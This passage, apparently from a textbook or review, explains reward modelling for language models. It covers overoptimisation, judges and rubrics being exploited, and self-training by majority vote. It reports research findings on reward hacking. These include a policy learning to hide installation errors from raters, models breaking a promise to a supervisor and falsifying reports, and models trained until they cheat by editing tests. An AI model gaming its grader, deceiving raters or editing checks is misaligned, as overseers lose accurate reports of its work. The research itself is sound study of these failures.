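Lambert derives the training loss from this formula in *Reward Modeling*. A language model with one extra output computes the scores, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference is again the prediction minus the target, where the prediction is that probability and the target is 1.

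Suppose that, for one prompt, raters prefer answer B to answer A 80% of the time and answer C to B 90% of the time. As with forecasts, this loss is lowest when the predictions match those rates, so training puts B's score log 4 = 1.39 above A's and C's score log 9 = 2.20 above B's. With A at 0, the scores are 0, 1.39 and 3.58. These scores also predict that raters would prefer C to A with odds of 4 × 9 = 36 to 1, or 97% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two. If raters turn out to prefer C to A only 85% of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, and the formula is wrong for these raters.

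The scores could equally be 100, 101.39 and 103.58, because the formula uses only differences. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's scores can be shifted by a different constant, and a score of 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a score of 2 on another. The comparisons also don't determine a maximum score, since a new answer could beat C by any margin. GRPO needs neither the constant nor the maximum because it subtracts each group's mean.

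The scale of a learned reward depends on how much noise we assume in raters' choices. Suppose the true values of two answers differ by 1, and raters respond to that difference divided by s, the size of their random errors. Raters with s = 1 pick the better answer 73% of the time, and more careful raters with s = 0.5 pick it 88% of the time. The formula used to fit the reward model assumes s = 1, so for the same two answers it gives a difference of 1 from the first group's choices and 2 from the second's. Under a KL penalty, that doubling changes the best policy. If raters always agree, the loss keeps falling as the fitted difference grows, so no finite difference minimizes it.

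The missing zero does not affect which policy is best if raters see everything that matters and choose according to the formula with a known s. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the choice probabilities then determine the total reward of every course of action, up to a single constant added to all of them. Real reward models fall short of this because they learn from a limited number of comparisons, made by people who may not see everything.

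### The rise and fall of the true reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimises a reward model's score for too long. Asking people throughout training would have cost too much, so they treated the score from a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true value. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

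The researchers optimised each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while PPO trains the policy itself. They measured how far the result had moved from the original policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 answers per prompt correspond to d = 2.4. The gold score's gain followed these curves:

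best-of-n: gain = d(a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − c·log d)

The constants a and c differ between methods and proxies. If a = 1 and c = 0.2 for best-of-n, for example, the gain peaks at d = a/(2c) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing among more answers than that makes the chosen one worse, but the proxy score keeps rising, so an engineer who watches only the proxy would miss the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

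Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, but making four passes over the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from training against the proxy than a smaller one did, though their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

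Ordinary noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy will then, on average, score only 1 above average on the gold score, because the rest of its proxy score is noise. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high for the same reason. But a higher proxy score would still always mean a higher expected gold score. The fall must therefore come from another kind of error. For example, the proxy may use rules of thumb that stop working on unusual answers.

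The same problem occurs in methods that adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### How much optimisation the data can support

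Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their theory, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over the original policy can't exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N independent normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so even a perfect use of the data can do no better than pick the best of those.

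With σ = 1 and p = 0.01, the limit is 3.90 for 100,000 comparisons and 4.45 for a million. With 100,000 comparisons, increasing the divergence beyond 7.6 doesn't raise the limit further. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The same limit holds if raters choose noisily, and no method of fitting the reward model can exceed it. The formula bounds the gain but doesn't predict the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

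Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better than log M.

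The researchers used 300 comparisons per prompt throughout, so M grew only because the number of prompts rose from 2 to 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the benefit of more varied prompts as much as the benefit of more comparisons. The researchers used no human raters, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, so the experiments don't show where a real training run should stop.

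### Raters who see only part of the outcome

More comparisons don't help if the raters lack information. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only the log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose half of all installations succeed, and a success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. Installing normally is then worth 1 on average, which is better than the 0 from installing with errors hidden.

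After a hidden failure, the rater sees an empty log and has to guess what happened. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, they value the empty log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, and the reward model learns to prefer it. The honest method looks better only if the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is more than two thirds.

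Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Raters overestimate the learned policy more than they overestimate the best policy, so the learned one looks better to them. Raters who are too suspicious cause the opposite failure, overjustification. If a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater assumes that silence means nothing happened, the assistant learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved that when the state of the world fully determines what raters see, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't must show at least one of these failures.

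The engineer could try to model what each rater saw and inferred. Sometimes this identifies the true reward, but not in the example with hidden errors, because a success produces the same log whether or not error hiding was on. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that it was on, the rater's choices can identify only the weighted average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward of 6 in both cases fits the data, but so does a reward of 1 for a normal success and 51 for a success with error hiding, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 51 = 6. A policy trained on the second pair would always hide errors, and more comparisons of this kind could not show which pair is right.

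### Rubrics and the judges who apply them

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so engineers increasingly use language models to do the scoring. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the reward then approximates another model's representation of human values, including what that representation misses.

A common method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A language model acting as the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is the share of criteria met, usually weighted by importance. A low-quality answer can earn a high reward because the judge marked a criterion wrongly or because the criteria themselves were bad.

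Gupta and Joshi report an experiment that separates errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. On medical rubrics, a weak judge credited 10.3% of the criteria that a panel of stronger models considered unmet, and rejected 6.8% of those the panel considered met. As training went on, the policy exploited these errors more, and the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

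Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, replaced the judge with a fixed formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and used it to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward rose steadily while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, because most answers stopped before reaching a verdict. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, but the token limit cut answers off at around 200, and the verdict came last. Among answers that did give a verdict, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, though only about 35 answers still had one. The program applied the formula correctly, so the failure came entirely from the criteria.

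Judges also have weaknesses that policies can exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the answers became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another study, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. Judges that reason before scoring were harder to fool, but the policies trained on them learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to measure true quality.

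### Rewards taken from a model's probabilities

A judge can also answer a single question with a probability. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), an evaluator reads a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to "Yes". This reward raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the GSM8K problems from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as a reward based on the true answers. The evaluator was the model being trained, but a frozen copy of the original model worked about equally well.

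When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions insisted at length that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. The evaluator tended to rate whatever a solution asserted as correct, so the policy had learned to add more assertions.

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) compute the reward without asking a model any question. They use the log-probability that a second, usually larger model gives to each token of a response, so a response scores well if the second model might have written it. The method works for open-ended requests. Two language-model judges preferred the trained models' responses to those of the same models before training in 52.5% to 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Against a model trained on human-style preference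 data, the score was 44.0%. Gorbett and Shirazi call this a match, although their model lost more often than it won.

Part of the gain came from the training procedure rather than from what the second model had learned. With a second model whose weights were random, one trained policy still beat its starting point 55.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the best trained second model. The reward can also favor a popular misconception over the truth, because the misconception can be more predictable. Without a constraint, the policy with the highest reward would always write the response to which the second model assigns the highest probability. Gorbett and Shirazi saw no such collapse, but they trained only models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and tested no long runs.

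If a reference answer exists but no program can recognise its many correct forms, the policy's own probability of producing that answer can serve as the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a method called VeriFree, in which the policy writes its reasoning and a program then computes the probability that the policy would continue with the reference answer. If that probability is 0.3, sampling answers and checking for an exact match would give a reward of 1 for 30% of samples and 0 for the rest, on average. Using 0.3 as the reward gives the same average with less noise.

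Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers heavily. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35. RLPR averages the probabilities instead, which gives 0.9. On general questions, its reward ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model that judged the answers. Multiplying and averaging both give too little credit to reasoning that leads to a correct answer worded differently from the reference. Adding equivalent reference answers to VeriFree, which multiplies the probabilities, helped only slightly.

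### Does training teach a model to follow its grader?

When a grader rewards honesty and the developers also want honesty, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever earns reward, so observation under these conditions cannot tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety laboratory Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a method for distinguishing them by changing what the model has learned about the grader.

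The researchers wrote thousands of fictitious documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model follows the grader more than the leadership. The documents describe the preferences but never show a model acting on them, so the copies can't imitate an example. An earlier version that described only one party's preference failed because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same.

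The main experiment used four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In coding tasks, the preferences concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to follow the grader grew from the early to the late stages, whether the grader in the documents conflicted with users, the leadership or a fictitious EU law. When the conflict was between two of these other parties, the tendency to follow one over the other changed little. This is evidence against the explanation that later models merely absorb documents better.

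The researchers then tested the model's honesty by making it promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Late | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

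The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task done changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the behaviour, even though the leadership now supposedly wanted the opposite. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers checked the method on two models whose training they had not designed. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained both on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one point of style, the model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15, compared with 2 for its original.

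The o3 results come from one training run of one model family, and the evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The tested models were unfinished, so the results don't show how often the released o3 follows its grader over its developers. The results also can't show whether a model treats reward as an end in itself or a means to something else. A small difference doesn't prove that a model ignores its grader, because the fictitious facts didn't always influence behaviour in complex tasks, even when the model could recall them if asked.

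### Which remedy fits which failure

Most remedies address only one of these failures, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Failure | Remedy | What happened when researchers tried it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy moves too far from the answers that raters compared | KL penalty | In Gao and colleagues' runs, it did no better than stopping earlier |
| Raters see only part of the outcome | Model what they saw and inferred | Lang and colleagues found the best policy in 3 of 4 small tests, against none without the remedy |
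| The judge accepts certain empty phrases | Retrain the judge on those phrases | Gupta and Joshi report that wrong acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42 |
| The evaluator agrees with confident assertions | Show it the true answer on a few prompts | For Rentschler and Roberts, 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse |
| The rubric omits what matters | Write it with a reference answer at hand | Gupta and Joshi report a score of 35.9 instead of 32.0 on a medical benchmark |

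Modelling the raters requires the engineer to know what they would infer from each log, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of their three successes to luck. Modelling also can't recover information that the raters' choices don't contain; getting that information requires some raters to see the full outcome. Retraining the judge prevented every collapse in the experiment, but a new search still found phrases that the retrained judge wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the verdicts of four evaluators, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned a style of answer that most of them accepted.

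Bad scores can come from a bad rubric or from a judge that accepts empty phrases, and improving one won't fix the other, so an engineer has to find out which is at fault. One way is to have people or stronger models mark a sample of answers twice, once against the rubric and once without it. If they disagree with the judge about whether the answers meet the criteria, the judge needs work. If they agree about that but still dislike the answers, the rubric needs work.

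Højmark and colleagues tested no remedy for a model that follows its grader. The usual response to a proxy, adding training cases in which the proxy and the true goal differ, has a weakness here. The grader still has to reward the right behaviour in every such case, so a model that correctly predicts the grader earns that reward too. Penalising bad behaviour has the same weakness, because the model may learn only what the grader checks. The researchers suggest repeating their measurement during training, since a sudden rise could be a sign that the grader is rewarding something developers didn't intend.

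## Can a model be trained on its own answers with no outside label?

A language model can improve for a while with no judge, reference answer or human rater, because the answers it gives most often or most confidently tend to be more accurate than its others. How long the improvement lasts seems to depend on whether its mistakes on different questions have something in common.

### Voting on the answer

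In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the missing label with a vote among the model's own answers. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes 64 responses to a question. A program extracts the final answer from each response and uses the most common one as the pseudo-label, a target that comes from a model rather than from observation or a trusted judge. Responses whose final answer matches the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The GRPO algorithm then updates the model on 32 of the 64 responses, and the updated model votes again the next time the question comes up. The method is called "test-time" because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without the answer key.

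The table shows average accuracy in percent before and after this training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
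| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. But the gains on the larger MATH-500 are also big, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much there as it did when trained on the true answers to the same problems. Training on one benchmark also raised its accuracy on the others, so it wasn't just memorising its own answers.

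Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have learned mainly to stop and state an answer, so some of its gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and used 2,339 tokens on average, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of them and used 624 tokens on average. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

### When the majority is wrong

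Suppose the right answer to a question is 12. Of 16 sampled answers, one is 12, two are 15, and the other 13 are all wrong and all different. 15 wins the vote and becomes the label. The 13 scattered answers get a reward of 0, as they would with the true label. Only the rewards for the two 15s and the 12 are wrong, so 13 of the 16 rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong label still produces the correct reward, because the answer being scored is also wrong but differs from the label. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of its majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Its answers were so scattered that the most common one accounted for just 16.6% of them. Wrong answers can't scatter like this when a question has only a few options, which may be one reason the gains on the multiple-choice GPQA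 were small.

The share of right rewards can be high even when the model learns nothing. A reward of 0 for every answer would be right 15 times out of 16 here, but would give the model nothing to learn from. After subtracting the mean reward of 0.125, each answer of 15 has an advantage of +0.875, and every other answer, including the right one, has −0.125. Youden's index J for this question is 1 − 2/15 − 1 = −0.13, so training on this question alone would make the right answer rarer. The useful signal comes from questions where the majority is right, because all 16 rewards are then right.

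### Rewarding confidence

A vote needs final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards don't, because they use only the probabilities that the model assigns while it writes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several. One is the negative entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the answer. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. Another is self-certainty, the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the next-token distribution.

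If four possible tokens each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 1.39 and the self-certainty is 0. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.94 and the self-certainty rises to 0.43. Both rewards are therefore higher for answers in which one token was much more probable than the others at each step.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, collected results from papers that also trained on true answers. In six settings, INTUITOR, a self-certainty method, gave 76% to 111% of the improvement from training on true answers. In another six, majority voting gave 55% to 100%.

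The choice of formula matters more the longer training continues. In He and colleagues' experiments, rewarding the product of the token probabilities led to very short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict and brings the average down. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated most slowly.

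### The sharpening argument

He and colleagues, whose team includes several of TTRL's inventors, argue that all these rewards do the same thing: they sharpen the distribution of answers the model started with. For majority voting, the argument starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If the majority answer has probability p, the best policy gives it

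p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Its odds against all other answers grow by a factor of e^(1/β), and the other answers shrink in proportion. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.4, the right one has 0.3, and the remaining 0.3 is spread over many others. With β = 1, and with each round starting from the policy that the last one produced, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
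|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

If the right answer had started with a probability of 0.4, the same process would have made it nearly certain. Sharpening can therefore raise average accuracy a lot without adding any knowledge. If the majority answer is right on 60% of questions, a model whose single answers were right 40% of the time will score 60% once fully sharpened.

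The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that its probability rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the probability approaches 1, and its distance from 1 is multiplied by about e^(−1/β) each round. In the limit, the model gives only the original majority answer, and the different ways of reaching that answer keep their original relative probabilities.

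The stated rate matches the table, where every round reaches its best policy. A real gradient step moves only part of the way to that policy, so real training should be slower. The probability could also rise at every step but level off below 1, so the second assumption must include that the steps don't shrink too quickly. He and colleagues report experiments that support both assumptions. The first is more debatable because it assumes that training on other questions doesn't change the majority answer to this one.

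### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's own answers. At first, accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched or exceeded that of a run trained on true answers. Accuracy then fell while the share of answers agreeing with the majority kept rising. They tried five self-generated rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question, but performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the choices that had made training most stable, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

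Other researchers have seen the same thing. Gupta and Joshi cite a majority-vote run in which the accuracy of sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. They also cite a study of three models whose average accuracy stayed flat or improved, which hid the fact that the models had lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%.

To see what happens to individual problems, He and colleagues trained the same model on 25 of them, one at a time, for 100 passes each, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

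They then trained the model on each of six problems where the most confident answer was mostly wrong, and tested it on two others. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right. These were the two problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were favourable cases. But the result shows that training on a wrong answer to one problem can help with another, which the theorem doesn't cover.

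Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. In one test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model's sampled answers soon converged on those wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. The researchers suggest that so few problems change the model only locally. Another possible reason is that training stops by itself once all the sampled answers to each question agree, because they then earn the same reward and produce no gradient.

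Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from later training on true answers, so the time to collapse may help predict that gain. Measuring it took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would have needed. He and colleagues say that the test requires no true answers, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones, and computing that share requires true answers.

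Training worked better when the model checked its own answers on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, when it learned to produce wrong answers that it accepted, but their accuracy later recovered. The model's true performance rose throughout training and ended well above that of a model rewarded for low entropy. This advantage depends on checking being easier than solving, and in Countdown it is easier to evaluate an expression than to find one that reaches the target.

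### Why wrong votes may cancel out

Wilson and colleagues argue against analysing questions one at a time, because GRPO adds up the gradients of all the questions in a batch and uses the sum to change parameters that all questions share. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient did. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label has little effect on the question it belongs to.

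The harm from wrong majority answers depends on whether their gradient errors point in the same direction. Suppose that in a batch of 256 questions, each true gradient contributes 1 unit in a common direction. On 64 questions the majority is wrong, which adds an error of 3 units to each of those gradients. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 3 × √64 = 24, compared with 256 for the true signal. If they all point the same way, their sum has a length of 3 × 64 = 192. With four times as many questions, the ratio of error to signal falls from 0.09 to 0.05 when the errors are unrelated, but stays at 0.75 when they all point the same way.

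To measure this, Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority voting into two parts:

vote update = (1 − s) × true update + E,

where the true update is the one that true labels would give on the same answers, and E is perpendicular to it. The number s is the shrinkage. It changes only how far the model moves in the right direction, much as a lower learning rate would. The misdirection R is the length of E divided by the length of the true update. The cosine of the angle between the two updates is (1 − s)/√((1 − s)² + R²), so without misdirection they point the same way.

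The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority voting on 256 questions per step, with 16 answers per question. At the start, s was −0.06 and R was 0.43, with a cosine of 0.93. At step 10, R was 0.62, which they can't explain. By step 20, s was 0.02 and R was 0.24, with a cosine of 0.97, or an angle of 14 degrees.

Even two updates from true labels differ if they come from different questions. To remove this sampling noise, Wilson and colleagues split the questions into halves and measured the cosine between a vote update on one half and a true update on the other. They divided this cosine by the geometric mean of two others, one between the vote updates on the two halves and one between the true updates. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the result is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831) = 0.997. For all five models tested, three Qwen and two Llama, it was 1 within the margin of error. In a large enough batch, then,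 votes and true labels would move an untrained model in almost the same direction.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

If the argument is right, the pattern of the errors should matter more than their number. Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the true rewards for the same set of answers. They flipped rewards at random in one version and flipped the same share by a rule in the other, marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The table shows the corrected cosine between each version's update and the true update. Sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

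| Rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips shrink the expected update by the factor J without changing its direction. Flips that follow a rule repeat the same error on every question, and at a 30% flip rate they turn the update away from the direction of the true update.

Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these answers and scored 0.997. Self-certainty scored 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for answer length, because it favours confident answers on every question, whether or not they are right. On the two Llama models, it scored only 0.79 and 0.76 even with the correction. This is a reason to prefer majority voting to self-certainty where voting is possible.

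The choice of voting model also matters. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current model's labels with the untrained model's. The replacement labels were almost as accurate, at 33% of questions correct compared with 35%, but they delivered only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current model's labels.

### Where true labels still won

Training with voting produced a less accurate model than training with true labels, even though the updates at each step were similar. Wilson and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with true labels on the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, they tested both copies on MATH-500, which was almost entirely absent from the training data. Voting raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, and true labels raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to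 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true labels.

Voting achieved about 90% of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers. Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap, so errors that a larger batch would average out are probably not the cause.

One possible cause is that small errors build up from step to step. Over nine steps, the errors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for true updates, so their sum grew slightly faster than it would have if their directions had been unrelated. The effect is weak, but it could matter over hundreds of steps.

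### How far the two accounts agree

The two accounts conflict over whether training can correct a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues found that the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of voting, it was right on 13 of those 66 (20%). Drawing new samples from the same model would have changed about 7%. In the TTRL experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Sharpening each question separately can't produce such gains, so the theorem's assumption of a fixed majority fails for a substantial share of questions. In their own experiments with pairs of problems, He and colleagues also found evidence of this.

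However, 53 of the 66 wrong majorities stayed wrong, and voting improved single answers far more than majority answers, both of which fit the sharpening account. The single-problem experiments don't contradict Wilson and colleagues, because with only one problem there are no other questions to outweigh a wrong label. Collapse also came sooner when He and colleagues updated the model on one question at a time, as one would expect if errors cancel out in larger batches.

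The two studies differ most in training length. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 26 steps, less than one pass through their data, while the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps. Cancellation may explain the early gains, and accumulated errors may explain the later collapse. Neither team measured the direction of the errors all the way to a collapse, which would be needed to test this. Wilson and colleagues also expect voting to fail when a model revisits the same questions many times, but the runs with 32 problems did this for 600 steps without collapsing.

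Both accounts predict problems when a model makes the same mistake on many questions, for example because it learned a common misconception. Majority votes would then reinforce the misconception across the whole batch. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no formal framework yet exists for telling when self-generated labels are reliable.

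### Random rewards that seemed to work

Gains from voting are hard to interpret because some models improve even with random rewards, as the earlier Qwen result on MATH-500 showed. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who obtained that result, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, initially 49.4%, rose by these amounts:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
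|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For this model, rewards based on the votes apparently raised accuracy only about 6 points more than random rewards did. The spurious rewards failed on Llama and OLMo2 models, and they did little for the Qwen model on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. Rewards based on true answers clearly helped on that test, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

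Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, such as 20%. A probability of 0.5 can therefore rise by 0.1 in one update, but a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. Random rewards would otherwise push probabilities up and down equally on average, but clipping can make them strengthen whatever the model already does often.

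Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% with no training, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21.4 from training with random rewards. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues write that such gains don't reflect genuine improvements in capability.

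A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems (contamination). This would explain why it could complete over half of them when given the first 60% of each. Gupta and Joshi add that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, propose a third explanation, the strength of the model, and reject clipping as the cause. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found.

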